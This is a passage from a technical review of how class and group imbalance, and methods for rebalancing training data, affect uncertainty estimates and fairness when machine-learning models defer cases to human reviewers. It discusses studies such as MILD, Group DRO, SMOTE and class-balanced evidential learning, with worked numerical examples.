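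Imbalance can also affect the choice between several experts. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, study a router that sends each case to one of several existing models. If one expert is best for most cases, the router may learn to ignore a specialist that is best for only a few. Their method, MILD, gives each expert k a score f(x, k) for case x and minimises

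λ‖f‖² + (1/m) Σᵢ Σₖ rₖ(xᵢ, yᵢ) · ln Σⱼ exp[(f(xᵢ, j) − f(xᵢ, k)) / ρₖ]

The first term penalises complex routers, and m is the number of training cases. The reward rₖ is high when the other experts are wrong or expensive on that case. The margin ρₖ corrects for imbalance, because dividing by a smaller margin increases the penalty for an undeserved low score. The theory suggests margins roughly proportional to the cube root of how often each expert is the right choice. For experts that suit 70%, 20% and 10% of cases, the margins would be in the ratio 1.9 to 1.3 to 1.

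Cortes and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently flexible router, if the training loss (excluding the complexity penalty) is within ε of its minimum, then the deferral loss is within √(2ε) of its minimum. This bound is loose when ε is small, since an ε of 0.02 allows an excess deferral loss of 0.2.

They compared MILD with an earlier method using three simulated experts that covered 70%, 20% and 10% of cases:

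| Photographs | Error rate, earlier method | Error rate, MILD | Share sent to the rarest expert, earlier method | Share sent to the rarest expert, MILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2% | 4.0% | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| House numbers | 4.7% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 34.9% | 33.7% | 0.04% | 10.1% |

The improvement on house numbers was substantial, and the older method almost never used the specialist on Tiny ImageNet. Such a router might help a hospital that has a specialist in a disease that mainly affects a minority. But MILD has no fairness constraint, and these experiments did not measure results for demographic groups.

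### Abstaining when the evidence rules out both answers

O'Neill and Costello propose a different reason to abstain. They group people who match on every recorded variable, and require the model to predict the same outcome for everyone in a group. The model tests whether it is plausible that nobody in a new group of the same size has the outcome, or that everybody does. If the data rule out both, the model abstains. If both remain plausible, it must still predict, and uses larger groups of people who match on only some of the variables to help it choose.

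The strictness of the test varies by data set. On the Adult income data, the model rejects an answer with a probability below 5 in 100 million. These are the results of that test for four groups:

| Positives in the group | Chance of no positives in a new group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 4.9% | Predict |
| 51 of 100 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | Abstain |
| 8 of 20 | 0.08% | Predict |
| 50 of 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Abstain |

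The first two cases resemble the paper's own examples. Abstaining makes sense for the group of 100, since either prediction would be wrong for about half of them and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. A human could look for information that the data set lacks. In the COMPAS data, the method abstained on a group of 126 men, 45% of whom had reoffended, while all three comparison models predicted that none would.

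The other two rows show a serious problem with using this test for deferral. A prediction of "negative" would be right for 95% of the group of 1,000, but the model abstains because it assigns a very high probability to the group containing some positives. It makes a prediction for the group of 20, although either answer would be wrong for at least 40% of them. O'Neill and Costello attribute abstention to a large sample combined with a rate near 50%, but at this strictness about two dozen people with each outcome are enough to cause it, even if one outcome is rare.

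The rule therefore avoids deferring small groups by leaving their uncertain predictions unreviewed. On Adult, it abstained on 50.4% of people. The groups it abstained on averaged about 360 members, while those it made predictions for averaged about 17. It abstained on 9.6% of people in COMPAS and 11.3% in a bank marketing data set.

On the people it did not abstain on, the method was 94.2% accurate on Adult and 77.6% on COMPAS, compared with 93.4% and 68.7% for a neural network. But the method's data included the outcomes of everyone it was predicting, while the network had trained on only 80% of them. COMPAS has fewer than four people per group on average, so the method can often do well by repeating outcomes in its data. O'Neill and Costello leave a test on new people to future work, and until then the accuracy figures are weak evidence that the rule predicts well.

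In *Reasonable Doubt in the Face of Bias*, Barker and Kazakov (2026) present EviFair, a monitor that combines evidential uncertainty with a sensitivity analysis to flag predictions that depend too much on a protected attribute. They report large reductions in group disparities on standard data sets, with little loss of predictive performance. EviFair can catch a model that treats two similar people differently because of their race, but it would help less with a model that wrongly ignores group differences, like the earlier one with a single drug response rate.

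### Which rules need to know a person's group

Some of these rules require the person's group to decide a new case, while others use that information only in training or not at all.

| Rule | Does it need the group when deciding a new case? |
|---|---|
| One uncertainty threshold for everyone | No |
| Separate thresholds for each group | Yes |
| Random deferral to match score distributions | Yes |
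| Learning to defer with a fairness penalty | Not necessarily, but training needs it |
| Separate thresholds for each class | No |
| MILD | No |
| Abstaining when the evidence rules out both answers | Only if the group is one of the recorded variables |
| EviFair | Probably, to test how much the prediction depends on it |

Setting deferral thresholds by group can make deferral fairer but create legal problems. *Unequal Uncertainty* suggests group-specific thresholds as a less discriminatory alternative to a single threshold. But if deferral is a disadvantage, deferring someone because the threshold for their race is lower looks like direct discrimination, which an institution generally can't justify in law. Race is also among the special categories of personal data for which the UK still restricts fully automated decisions. A lender that used race to set its thresholds might therefore need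 meaningful human review even for cases the model doesn't defer.

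## What balancing the training data does to uncertainty estimates

A developer can also try to correct for unequal groups by changing how much each group counts in training. Undersampling drops examples from the larger group, and oversampling repeats examples from the smaller one. Reweighting gives the smaller group's examples more weight in the loss, and synthetic augmentation adds artificial examples to that group. Group DRO, which Jones and colleagues used, in effect adjusts the groups' weights during training. Researchers designed these methods to improve predictions, but some make the uncertainty estimates worse.

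### Counting the same patients more than once

Giving an example a weight of w in the likelihood has the same effect as including it w times. In the earlier drug example, 720 of 900 patients in group A and 30 of 100 in group B responded, and the model estimates a separate response rate for each group. Giving B's patients a weight of 9 is equivalent to observing 270 responses among 900 patients. This reduces the standard deviation of B's rate from 0.045 to 0.015, although the data include no new patients. A nominal 95% interval for B's rate then contains the true rate only about half the time.

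| Treatment | Patients counted, A | Patients counted, B | Standard deviation, A | Standard deviation, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 0.013 | 0.045 |
| B weighted by 9, or copied until it has 900 | 900 | 900 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Both weighted, total kept at 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| A cut to 100 patients | 100 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.045 |

Undersampling gives a posterior that is correct for the remaining data, but it discards the data from 800 patients and triples the uncertainty about group A. This makes the uncertainty about the two groups almost equal without adding any information about group B.

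The third row follows a convention from survey statistics. As *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data* (2023) explains, analysts scale the weights to add up to the sample size so that the posterior doesn't become too narrow. This scaling controls the total amount of evidence but not each group's share, so B's standard deviation is still less than half of what it should be.

None of these treatments noticeably changes the estimated rates, because each group has its own rate. Weights only help when the groups share parameters and no single setting fits both groups best. With a single rate for both groups, equal weights move the estimate from 0.75 to 0.55. If the weights add up to 1,000, the posterior standard deviation is 0.016. But if we repeatedly drew new samples of 900 and 100 patients, the weighted estimate would vary with a standard deviation of 0.024.

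Survey statisticians correct for this by stretching the posterior to match the variation they expect between samples. Lee (2026) did this in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Hurdle Beta-Binomial Model for Survey-Weighted Bounded Counts* for 6,785 American childcare centres with weights from 1 to 462. By a standard formula, the unequal weights meant that the survey held about as much information as 1,803 equally weighted centres. In simulations, the corrected 90% intervals for the main effects contained the true value 82% to 88.5% of the time. The correction did not work for the variation between states, which Lee had to estimate without weights.

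### Balancing the classes

Balancing classes also raises the predicted probability of the rarer class. In the invented data set where 2.9% of 10,000 people have a disease, training on equal numbers of sick and healthy people multiplies everyone's predicted odds of disease by about 33. Suppose three sampled networks would have given a patient probabilities of 1%, 3% and 5%. After balancing, these become 25%, 51% and 64%, and their standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 16 percentage points. The networks' log-odds differ exactly as much as before, but the probabilities are now further from zero, so boundary suppression no longer shrinks their standard deviation. With a deferral threshold chosen before balancing, the model would now defer far more people.

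Several studies have observed this shift in probabilities. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on SMOTE, which creates new examples of a rare class by interpolating between existing ones. The review cites simulations in which undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all made logistic regression strongly overestimate the probability of the rare class. These methods balanced errors between the classes no better than moving the decision threshold. None of the 71 empirical studies the review examined reported a measure of calibration.

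Some balancing methods distort predicted probabilities more than others. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested ensembles of decision trees on five data sets and measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. SMOTE widened this gap by 0.009. On a data set with 70 common examples for every rare one, undersampling widened it from 0.008 to 0.395, partly because so few examples remained. The correction for prior shift described earlier fixes the distortion from undersampling but not from SMOTE, which also changes the distribution of examples within the rare class. Liu writes that recalibrating on held-out data eliminates the distortion, but the paper reports a reduction of at most 66%.

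Another common scheme weights each combination of group and label so that group and label are unrelated in the weighted data. In the invented data, each of group B's 200 positives gets a weight of 0.145, so together they count as 29, and B appears to have a disease rate of 2.9% instead of 20%. The posterior standard deviation of B's rate also falls from 1.3 to 0.5 percentage points, so the model is more certain about a rate that is wrong.

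Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated this scheme 3,000 times with a smaller group that made up 20% of the data and had a disease rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' false negative rates, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the smaller group, whose false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points. Overall accuracy hardly changed. They did not study uncertainty, but boundary suppression could stop a variance threshold from catching the extra missed cases.

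### Weights in a neural network

A large network can often fit every training example, and importance weights then matter much less. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights affect a network early in training but that the effect fades once the network separates the classes. In their experiments, weight decay restored some of the effect, while dropout did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of why the effect fades.

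The effect of weighting on the uncertainty estimate depends on the approximation. In the earlier Laplace example, a network weight affects only one group of 100 people. If half of them have the disease and the network can't predict which, giving the group a weight of 9 cuts the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.07. If all of them have the disease, the network can fit them perfectly, and with a prior precision of 1 the same weighting cuts the standard deviation only from 0.49 to 0.40. The false certainty is therefore worse for groups with unpredictable outcomes.

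Reweighting can raise the small group's uncertainty under Monte Carlo dropout, even though it lowers it under the exact posterior. In the earlier example with weight decay, dropout gave a standard deviation of 0.27 for a group of 900 and 0.16 for a group of 100. Giving the small group a weight of 9 makes its training loss the same as the large group's, so its standard deviation under dropout rises to 0.27. Its standard deviation under the exact posterior falls from 0.071 to 0.032. Reweighting the same data could therefore raise or lower the small group's deferral rate, depending on which approximation the developer uses.

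### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train a network to minimise the largest of the groups' average losses:

minimise over θ: max over g of Lg(θ)

Here Lg(θ) is the average loss in group g, so the size of the group doesn't affect it. With a single response rate for groups A and B, the solution is 0.50, where the two groups have the same loss. Weights of 40% for A and 60% for B would give the same solution.

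The group DRO objective takes a maximum over groups instead of adding up a term for each example, so it is not the logarithm of a likelihood times a prior. Training with it therefore gives a network but no posterior, and developers have to add one, for example with dropout or an ensemble. In this example, the prediction of 0.50 is useful for deferral even without a posterior. The uncertainty score of Madras and colleagues reaches its maximum of 1 at 0.50, so the model would defer everyone, whereas with the pooled rate of 0.75 it deferred nobody in B.

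Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO had little effect on two of their three data sets until they stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. A network with almost no loss on any training example has almost no loss on its worst group, so Group DRO has little left to reduce. On the CelebA test set, networks trained with Group DRO and networks trained the ordinary way both classified only 41% of blond men correctly. With much stronger weight decay, accuracy on blond men was 87% with Group DRO and 38% with ordinary training. Stopping training early worked about as well for Group DRO.

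On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues increased weight decay a thousandfold. In a Bayesian network, the same change would make the prior's standard deviation about 32 times smaller, and an approximate posterior built with that prior would be narrower where data are scarce. Jones and colleagues found that group DRO can still help with deferral by giving the groups similar accuracy before any cases are deferred.

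### Skin lesions, brain tumours and Alzheimer's disease

Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, directly tested how balancing affects uncertainty by comparing ordinary training, training on equal numbers from each group, and Group DRO. For each method, they trained three networks and ran each 20 times with dropout, which gave 60 predictions per image. They measured uncertainty as entropy for the first two tasks and as total variance for the third.

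They defined the fairness gap as the absolute difference in performance between two groups. They then removed the most uncertain predictions and measured the gap again on the rest. If the uncertainty scores work for both groups, performance should rise and the gap should shrink.

The three tasks were:

- **Skin lesions:** classifying photographs into eight types of lesion, for patients aged 60 or over and under 60.
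- **Brain tumours:** outlining tumours on scans, for large and small tumours. The Dice score measures overlap with the correct outline, and 100 is a perfect match.
- **Alzheimer's disease:** predicting scores on two clinical tests, ADAS-13 and MMSE, from brain scans of patients under 70 and aged 70 or over.

Each cell below gives the gap before any predictions were removed, followed by what happened to it as the researchers removed uncertain ones.

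| Measure | Ordinary training | Balanced data | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, accuracy | 1.9 points, shrank | 0.6 points, grew | 1.2 points, grew slightly |
| Whole tumour, Dice score | 3.4, shrank | 1.1, grew | 3.6, shrank |
| ADAS-13, typical error | 1.50, did not shrink | 1.73, grew | 1.02, shrank |
| MMSE, typical error | 0.16, shrank | 0.16, grew | 0.05, shrank |

Balanced training narrowed the initial gap for skin lesions and whole tumours, but in all four rows the gap grew as uncertain predictions were removed. For two smaller regions inside the tumour, the gap did not grow, but the Dice scores of both groups fell, so the model was more certain about some of its worse outlines. Mehta and colleagues conclude that making performance fairer can lead to poor uncertainty estimates. They also write that balancing slightly narrowed the initial gap for Alzheimer's disease,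 but in their tables it widened for ADAS-13 and stayed the same for MMSE.

The main problem with this comparison is that the balanced training sets were also smaller:

| Task | Ordinary training and Group DRO | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (60 or over, under 60) | 7,938 and 10,912 | 4,166 each |
| Brain tumours (large, small) | 168 and 30 | 30 each |
| Alzheimer's disease (under 70, 70 or over) | 163 and 440 | 163 each |

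The balanced tumour model was trained on as many small tumours as the ordinary one, but its Dice score for outlining them was lower, at 83.5 compared with 87.0. Training on large tumours evidently helped the ordinary model outline small ones. To separate the effect of balance from the effect of a smaller training set, the researchers could have trained a model on 60 scans in the original proportions, or about 51 large and 9 small tumours. Group DRO kept all the data, and its gap grew in only one of the four rows.

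Balancing the training data can narrow the gap between groups by making the model worse for both, as happened with squamous cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. The ordinary training set had 470 photographs of this cancer from older patients and 52 from younger ones, and balancing cut the 470 to 52. Of 24 test photographs from each group, the ordinary model recognised 20 from older patients and 13 from younger ones. The balanced model recognised 4 from older patients and 5 from younger ones, so the gap fell from 29 to 4 percentage points.

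The skin data are also a weak test of what happens to an under-represented group. The ordinary model was slightly less accurate for patients under 60, who made up 58% of the training photographs, than for older patients. With 1,985 test photographs per group, the difference between two accuracies of about 77% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so an initial gap of 1.9 points could easily be chance. When Mehta and colleagues split the same collection by sex, the ordinary model had no accuracy gap for balancing to close.

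Tumour size isn't a demographic characteristic, and small tumours may be harder to outline however many scans a model has seen. Removing uncertain voxels (three-dimensional pixels) also differs from sending a patient's whole scan to a doctor. The study is good evidence that a small initial gap doesn't guarantee fair deferral, but weaker evidence that balance itself damages uncertainty estimates, because losing more than half of the skin photographs or two thirds of the tumour scans could have caused the damage.

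### Language classifiers

Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*, found that the effect of debiasing on uncertainty estimates depends on who is in the test set. They tried seven debiasing methods and several uncertainty scores, including Monte Carlo dropout, on two tasks. One was to classify tweets as happy or sad, with the tweeter's dialect (African American or Standard American English) as the protected attribute. The other was to identify a person's profession from a short biography, with gender as the protected attribute. They measured the error rate among the kept predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage.

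When the test set had the same imbalance as the training data, debiasing generally worsened deferral, often much more than it reduced accuracy. On the biographies, a method that resamples within each profession lowered accuracy by 0.9% in relative terms but raised the average error among predictions that were not deferred by more than 25%. Another method, which penalises differences in loss between groups, lowered accuracy by 1.5% and raised that error by 34%.

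They then balanced the protected groups within each class of the test set. On the tweets, every debiasing method in this comparison now improved both accuracy and deferral. On the biographies, no method brought a notable improvement, but several did no harm. We would expect this if a debiased model fits a balanced population better than the one its training data came from. A hospital or employer should therefore test deferral on the mix of people it will serve.

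Mehta and colleagues also used balanced test sets, so the mix of people in the test can't explain why their results were worse, but the loss of training data might. One of the best methods in Kuzmin and colleagues' study reweights each combination of group and label, so it keeps every example. On the biographies, it made predictions fairer without making deferral worse, even on the imbalanced test set.

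Kuzmin and colleagues also simulated a human reviewer by replacing the most uncertain predictions with the correct answers. On the biographies, the method that penalises differences in loss started out about as fair as the other debiasing methods. Once the reviewer handled 15% of cases, it was less fair than a model with no debiasing. A real reviewer would make mistakes, so these results overstate how good the final decisions would be, but they still show that deferral can change which model is fairest.

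### Ensembles trained on different balanced subsets

An ensemble can train on balanced data without discarding most of the common class. In *TRUSWorthy*, Harmanani, Wilson and colleagues (2025) used ultrasound images of 6,607 prostate biopsy samples, of which 880 were cancerous. Each of their ten networks trained on all the cancers in the training set and a different random selection of twice as many benign samples. Each network used about 31% of the benign samples, but together the ten would cover about 97%.

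| Method | AUC | Calibration error | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 77.4% | 13.1% | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 78.3% | 5.6% | 66.1% | 74.9% |
| Ensemble with balanced subsets | 79.9% | 5.0% | 71.6% | 71.3% |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from using an ensemble. The further gain from the subsets was 0.6 percentage points, less than the variation between test folds. Deferral worked well overall. The average of sensitivity and specificity rose from about 71% to about 80% when the model rejected the most uncertain 40% of samples, and to over 90% when it rejected 80%.

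Using this design for demographic groups could make an ensemble appear more certain about the group with less data. Suppose each member gets all 100 patients from group B and a random 100 of the 900 from group A, and estimates a separate response rate for each group. Every member finds 30 responses among the same 100 patients in B, so they all estimate a rate of 0.30. Their estimates for A vary with a standard deviation of 0.038. Real networks would also disagree somewhat about B because of their different starting points, but the random subsets would add disagreement mainly about A.

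Resampling B as well would correct the uncertainty estimates in this example. If each member drew 100 patients from B with replacement, the members' estimates for B would vary by 0.046, close to the correct 0.045. Drawing 900 from A in the same way would give the correct 0.013. But the training data would no longer be balanced, so a developer who wants both balance and correct uncertainty estimates needs to separate the weights used for prediction from the resampling used for uncertainty.

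### Synthetic examples

Artificial examples can fill gaps in the data, but a model may count them as real evidence. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses a scheme that adds artificial examples until every combination of group and label is as large as the largest. In the invented disease data, this would mean adding 8,820 artificial positives to the 90 in group A. The full training set would have 35,640 records, 10,000 of them original.

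Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, balancing the training data with artificial examples narrows the gap in true positive rates between groups. The benefit shrinks if the artificial examples differ from real ones. With a perfect generator and unlimited data, the method is equivalent to reweighting. In practice, it can do better than reweighting if the generator fills in sparse regions of the data or has learned from other data.

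In their simulations, the gap in true positive rates was 0.28 without balancing, 0.24 with reweighting and 0.21 with SMOTE. An adaptive method that chose how many artificial examples to add to each combination reduced it to 0.14. On COMPAS, full balancing also narrowed the gap between men and women. But when the researchers set separate decision thresholds for each sex, models trained on the fully balanced data were sometimes less accurate than models trained on the original data.

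This work concerns predictions and does not measure uncertainty, but it bounds how far the fairness gap can differ from its ideal value. Apart from generator error, that bound shrinks only with the number of real examples, however many artificial ones the developer adds. By contrast, a standard posterior would narrow with every artificial example. If a generator expanded group B from 100 patients to 900, the standard deviation of B's response rate would be about 0.015, the same as with a weight of 9.

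*On Consistent Bayesian Inference from Synthetic Data* (2023) offers a way to avoid this. It generates many artificial data sets, computes a posterior from each and mixes the posteriors. For group B, the generator would draw a new response rate from the Beta(31, 71) posterior for each data set. The variation in these rates would reflect the uncertainty left by the original 100 patients. With 900 artificial patients per set, the mixture has a standard deviation of about 0.050, and with 9,000 it is 0.046, close to the correct 0.045. The method requires the generator's model to be compatible with the analyst's. If the generator had learned mainly from group A and made B's patients too much like A's, the mixture would reproduce that mistake.

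## Uncertainty methods that take account of class and group proportions

Balancing changes the training data but leaves the rest of the Bayesian calculation unchanged. Other methods build class and group proportions into the calculation, through the prior, the posterior, the decision or the network that outputs the uncertainty. A third set of methods needs no group labels and treats high uncertainty as a sign that a case is under-represented. Many of these methods improve accuracy on rare classes, but there is much less evidence that they improve the uncertainty estimates used for deferral in small groups.

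### A prior that favours small groups

The usual Gaussian prior favours small network weights, regardless of how they affect each group. Rudner and colleagues replace it with a group-aware prior, which favours network weights that would do well if the small groups were common. To build this prior, they weight each example in a small data set with known group labels by (N/N_g)^γ, where N is the size of that data set and N_g the size of the example's group. With 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, γ = 1 makes the two groups count equally, and γ = 2 makes group B count nine times as much as group A. Their experiments used values of γ from 1.5 to 4.

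Training then finds the single most probable set of weights θ by minimising

training loss + (τ/2)‖θ − μ‖² + λ · L(θ + ρε)

The middle term is a Gaussian prior with mean μ and precision τ. L is the average loss on the reweighted data, and λ scales it. The shift ρε moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises this loss most. A network can fit a small group's few examples by luck, and the shift penalises solutions that would stop working if the weights changed slightly.

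These are the accuracies for the worst-off group:

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75% | 47% | 66% |
| Group DRO | 91% | 89% | 78% |
| Group-aware prior | 94% | 90% | 78% |

Unlike Group DRO, the prior needs group labels only for a validation set, which in CelebA has 19,867 of the 202,599 photographs. However, it lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95% to 92%. The shift in the weights mattered most on this data set. When Rudner and colleagues retrained only the last layer, the shift raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 83% to 90%. The prior still relies on very few people, since the part of the validation set used for it would contain only about 170 blond men.

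The result is one network with no uncertainty over its weights. Rudner and colleagues suggest that computing the full posterior could give more reliable uncertainty estimates, but in the earlier drug example it would make them worse. If we use the model with a single response rate, leave out the shift, and count both groups equally in the prior, the prior has the same effect as λ extra patients, 55% of whom responded. With λ = 1,000, the posterior mean moves from 0.75 to 0.65, which is fairer to group B, but the standard deviation falls from 0.014 to 0.011 because the prior counts as 1,000 patients who were never observed.

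### Class sizes and costs in one objective

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Long-tailed Classification from a Bayesian-decision-theory Perspective*, bring the proportions into the posterior and the decision together. Long-tailed data have a few common classes, called the head, and many rare ones, called the tail. Their starting point is the integrated risk, a standard quantity in decision theory:

R(d) = E over cases (x, y) of [ E over θ from p(θ | D) of ℓ(θ, d(x)) ]

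Here d(x) is the decision about case x and ℓ is the loss from making it. The inner average runs over the posterior and the outer one over the population of future cases. Li and Zhang assume a population in which every class is equally common, so they divide each training example's contribution by the size of its class, n_y. They then maximise a bound on the corresponding gain:

Σᵢ (1/n_yᵢ) · E_q[ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) + Σₖ u(k, yᵢ) ln p(k | xᵢ, θ) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

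The approximate posterior q is an ensemble, usually of three networks. The utility u(k, d) is the value of deciding d when the true class is k. For ordinary accuracy, it is 1 if the decision is right and 0 otherwise, which makes the bracket twice the log-likelihood. Exact inference with this objective would therefore count every example twice, adding to the false certainty that class weights can create. The last term includes a repulsive force that pushes ensemble members toward different weights.

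Li and Zhang (2025), in *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification*, develop the same framework further, with utilities for particular mistakes, such as taking a bird for a plane. Both papers measure the False Head Rate, the share of tail cases that the model assigns to a head class. Here are the rates when half of the classes count as tail:

| Photographs | Ordinary network | RIDE, an earlier ensemble | Li and Zhang |
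|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.9% | 17.8% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.0% | 39.5% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | 12.8% | 11.4% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement over the ordinary network came without the special utility. With the utility for ordinary accuracy, the rate of tail cases classified as head fell to 38.6%. The special utility, which penalises these errors, lowered the rate to 31.3%, and overall accuracy stayed at 49.9%.

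As printed, the formula for that penalty can favour the mistake it is meant to discourage. At test time, the model chooses the decision d with the highest Σₖ u(k, d) ln p(k | x), added up over the ensemble. Suppose a correct diagnosis has a utility of 1, a false alarm 0 and a missed disease −1. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so multiplying it by −1 raises the score for "healthy". The model would then diagnose the disease only if its probability were above 62%. An older rule weights the utilities by the probabilities themselves and would diagnose the disease above 33%, but Li and Zhang consider that version less stable in training. Their measured results go in the intended direction, so they may have applied the penalty differently in their experiments.

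The assumption that classes are equally common suits benchmarks with balanced test sets but few clinics. In the invented disease data, it turned a 3% chance of disease into 51%. Li and Zhang acknowledge that other populations need a more general ratio, the class's share of future cases divided by its share of the training data. If a hospital's patients have the same class proportions as the training data, that ratio is 1 for every class and the correction has no effect.

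The 2025 paper includes a test on photographs of skin lesions, where the largest class had about 60 times as many examples as the smallest. The method's accuracy on the tail classes was 44.1%, compared with 38.5% for an ordinary network and 44.0% for a simple class-weighted loss. Its average False Head Rate was 28.5%, compared with 36.7% for the class-weighted loss. The method therefore made fewer of the mistakes that matter most than the class-weighted loss did, but recognised rare lesions about equally often.

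Li and Zhang compare the entropy of their ensemble's prediction with RIDE's ordinary confidence as measures of uncertainty. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10% for their method and 24% for RIDE. The two were close at separating right predictions from wrong ones, which matters more for deferral, with AUCs of 81.2% and 80.5%. The 2025 paper reports that the advantage held for common, intermediate and rare classes. The methods differ in both the trained model and the score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the score's contribution.

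### Correcting predictions for costs

A hospital may want to change the costs of different mistakes without training its network again. Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, leave the posterior as it is and train a second network, q, to correct its predictions. This needs only unlabelled cases and a table of costs. For each case, q minimises

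(expected cost of the decision) / M + KL(q ‖ p)

where p is the Bayesian network's averaged prediction and M is at least as large as the highest cost. Training alternates between choosing the cheapest decision under q and updating q.

Their synthetic example has 90 negative and 10 positive points in two overlapping clusters. A missed positive costs 1 and a false alarm costs 0.1, so the cheapest policy flags anyone whose probability of being positive exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. These were the average costs per case on new data with the same imbalance:

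| Approximate posterior | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Variational | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small batches | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Laplace | 0.021 | 0.018 |

The largest reduction in decision loss was 0.003 per case, equivalent to three fewer false alarms per 100 cases. The loss varied much more than this between the ten repeats, with standard deviations of 0.007 to 0.011. Vadera and colleagues call the gains marginal and suggest that the posteriors were already good.

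The objective also gives a reason to expect little improvement. For a given decision, the best q multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(−cost/M) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Someone with a 5% chance of being positive falls below the 9% threshold and is classed as negative, so the correction lowers the chance to 1.9%. Someone with a 15% chance is flagged, so the correction raises the chance to 16%. If training started from the Bayesian network's own decisions and q could fit every case perfectly, the correction would leave all of those decisions unchanged. Any improvement must come from how the second network smooths predictions across cases. The corrected probabilities also no longer estimate how often the outcome occurs, so they are a poor basis for an uncertainty score.

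Vadera and colleagues tested deferral directly by treating referral as one more decision with its own penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for a referral, the policy with the lowest expected penalty refers every case with more than a 20% chance of error. On CIFAR-10 photographs rotated by up to 30 degrees, the corrected network had lower penalties and higher accuracy on the cases it did not refer, at every referral penalty they tried. This is better evidence for the method than the synthetic example, but the ten classes were equally common. The study tested imbalance and deferral in separate experiments.

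### Class sizes in an evidential network

Xia, Dang and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-aware Health Diagnostics via Class-balanced Evidential Deep Learning*, show how class imbalance can make an evidential network's uncertainty estimates unreliable. They trained one on CIFAR-10 with equal classes, and in all ten classes its wrong predictions were more uncertain than its correct ones. After they reduced the number of examples in some classes, wrong predictions in those rare classes had very low uncertainty, so a deferral threshold would have accepted them.

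An evidential network estimates the evidence for each class and adds it to a prior value of 1. Each class's probability is its share of the total, and a larger total means more certainty. Xia and colleagues modify this method by averaging the loss within each class before averaging across classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. They also let the network learn the prior values instead of fixing them at 1, with a penalty that pulls the value for class c towards N/N_c, the total number of training examples divided by the number in that class.

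Pulling the prior this way can be risky. In the invented disease data, N/N_c is 34.5 for disease and 1.03 for health. If the prior took exactly these values, a patient for whom the network found no evidence would get a 97% probability of disease, with a standard deviation of only 3 percentage points. The usual prior would give 50% with a standard deviation of 29 points, which correctly reflects the lack of evidence. Learned values need not be this extreme, and they did better than fixed ones in the experiments.

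Xia and colleagues tested the method on three medical tasks. In the table, recall is the share of each class that the model recognised, averaged over classes. Error detection is the chance that a wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a right one.

| Task and rarest class | Measure | Ordinary evidential | Ensemble with oversampling | Class-balanced evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung sounds, 7.3% | Recall | 27% | 43% | 42% |
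| | Error detection | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| Skin lesions, 1.1% | Recall | 60% | 74% | 76% |
| | Error detection | 75% | 84% | 85% |
| Heartbeats, 0.5% | Recall | 39% | 73% | 78% |
| | Error detection | 84% | 60% | 91% |

The heartbeat results show most clearly that better accuracy on rare classes doesn't guarantee better uncertainty estimates. An ordinary network without rebalancing had a recall of 39% and an error detection of 85%. The oversampled ensemble nearly doubled the recall, but its uncertainty was almost useless for finding errors. Class-balanced evidential learning improved both recall and error detection.

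Xia and colleagues tested the method's two changes separately on this task and found that averaging the loss by class accounted for most of the gain in recall. Averaging by class alone raised recall from 39% to 69%, while the learned prior alone raised it to 42%. Each change alone improved error detection by 2 or 3 percentage points, and together they improved it by 7.

They also varied the imbalance, using only normal heartbeats and one abnormal type. As they cut the abnormal type from 35% to 9% of the original data set's size, error detection fell from 88% to 59% for the ordinary evidential network. It fell less, from 89% to 69%, for their network, which takes account of class sizes.

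The heartbeat test set has only 500 examples, so the rarest class would have two or three. Recognising one more of them would raise the average recall in a single run by 7 to 10 percentage points, which is more than the method's lead over the ensemble. Error detection is also reported for all classes combined. Xia and colleagues found the original fault by examining each class separately, and doing the same for the three medical tasks would show whether they had fixed it.

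### Treating mistakes as the rare class

Most predictions of a good classifier are right, so a network that learns to recognise mistakes has few examples of them. Li, Zheng and Zhang (2021), in *Identifying Incorrect Classifications with Balanced Uncertainty*, treat this as the imbalance that needs correcting. Their method, balanced true class probability, trains a second network to predict an uncertainty u, defined as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. It minimises

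(1 − s)^γ · (û − u)²

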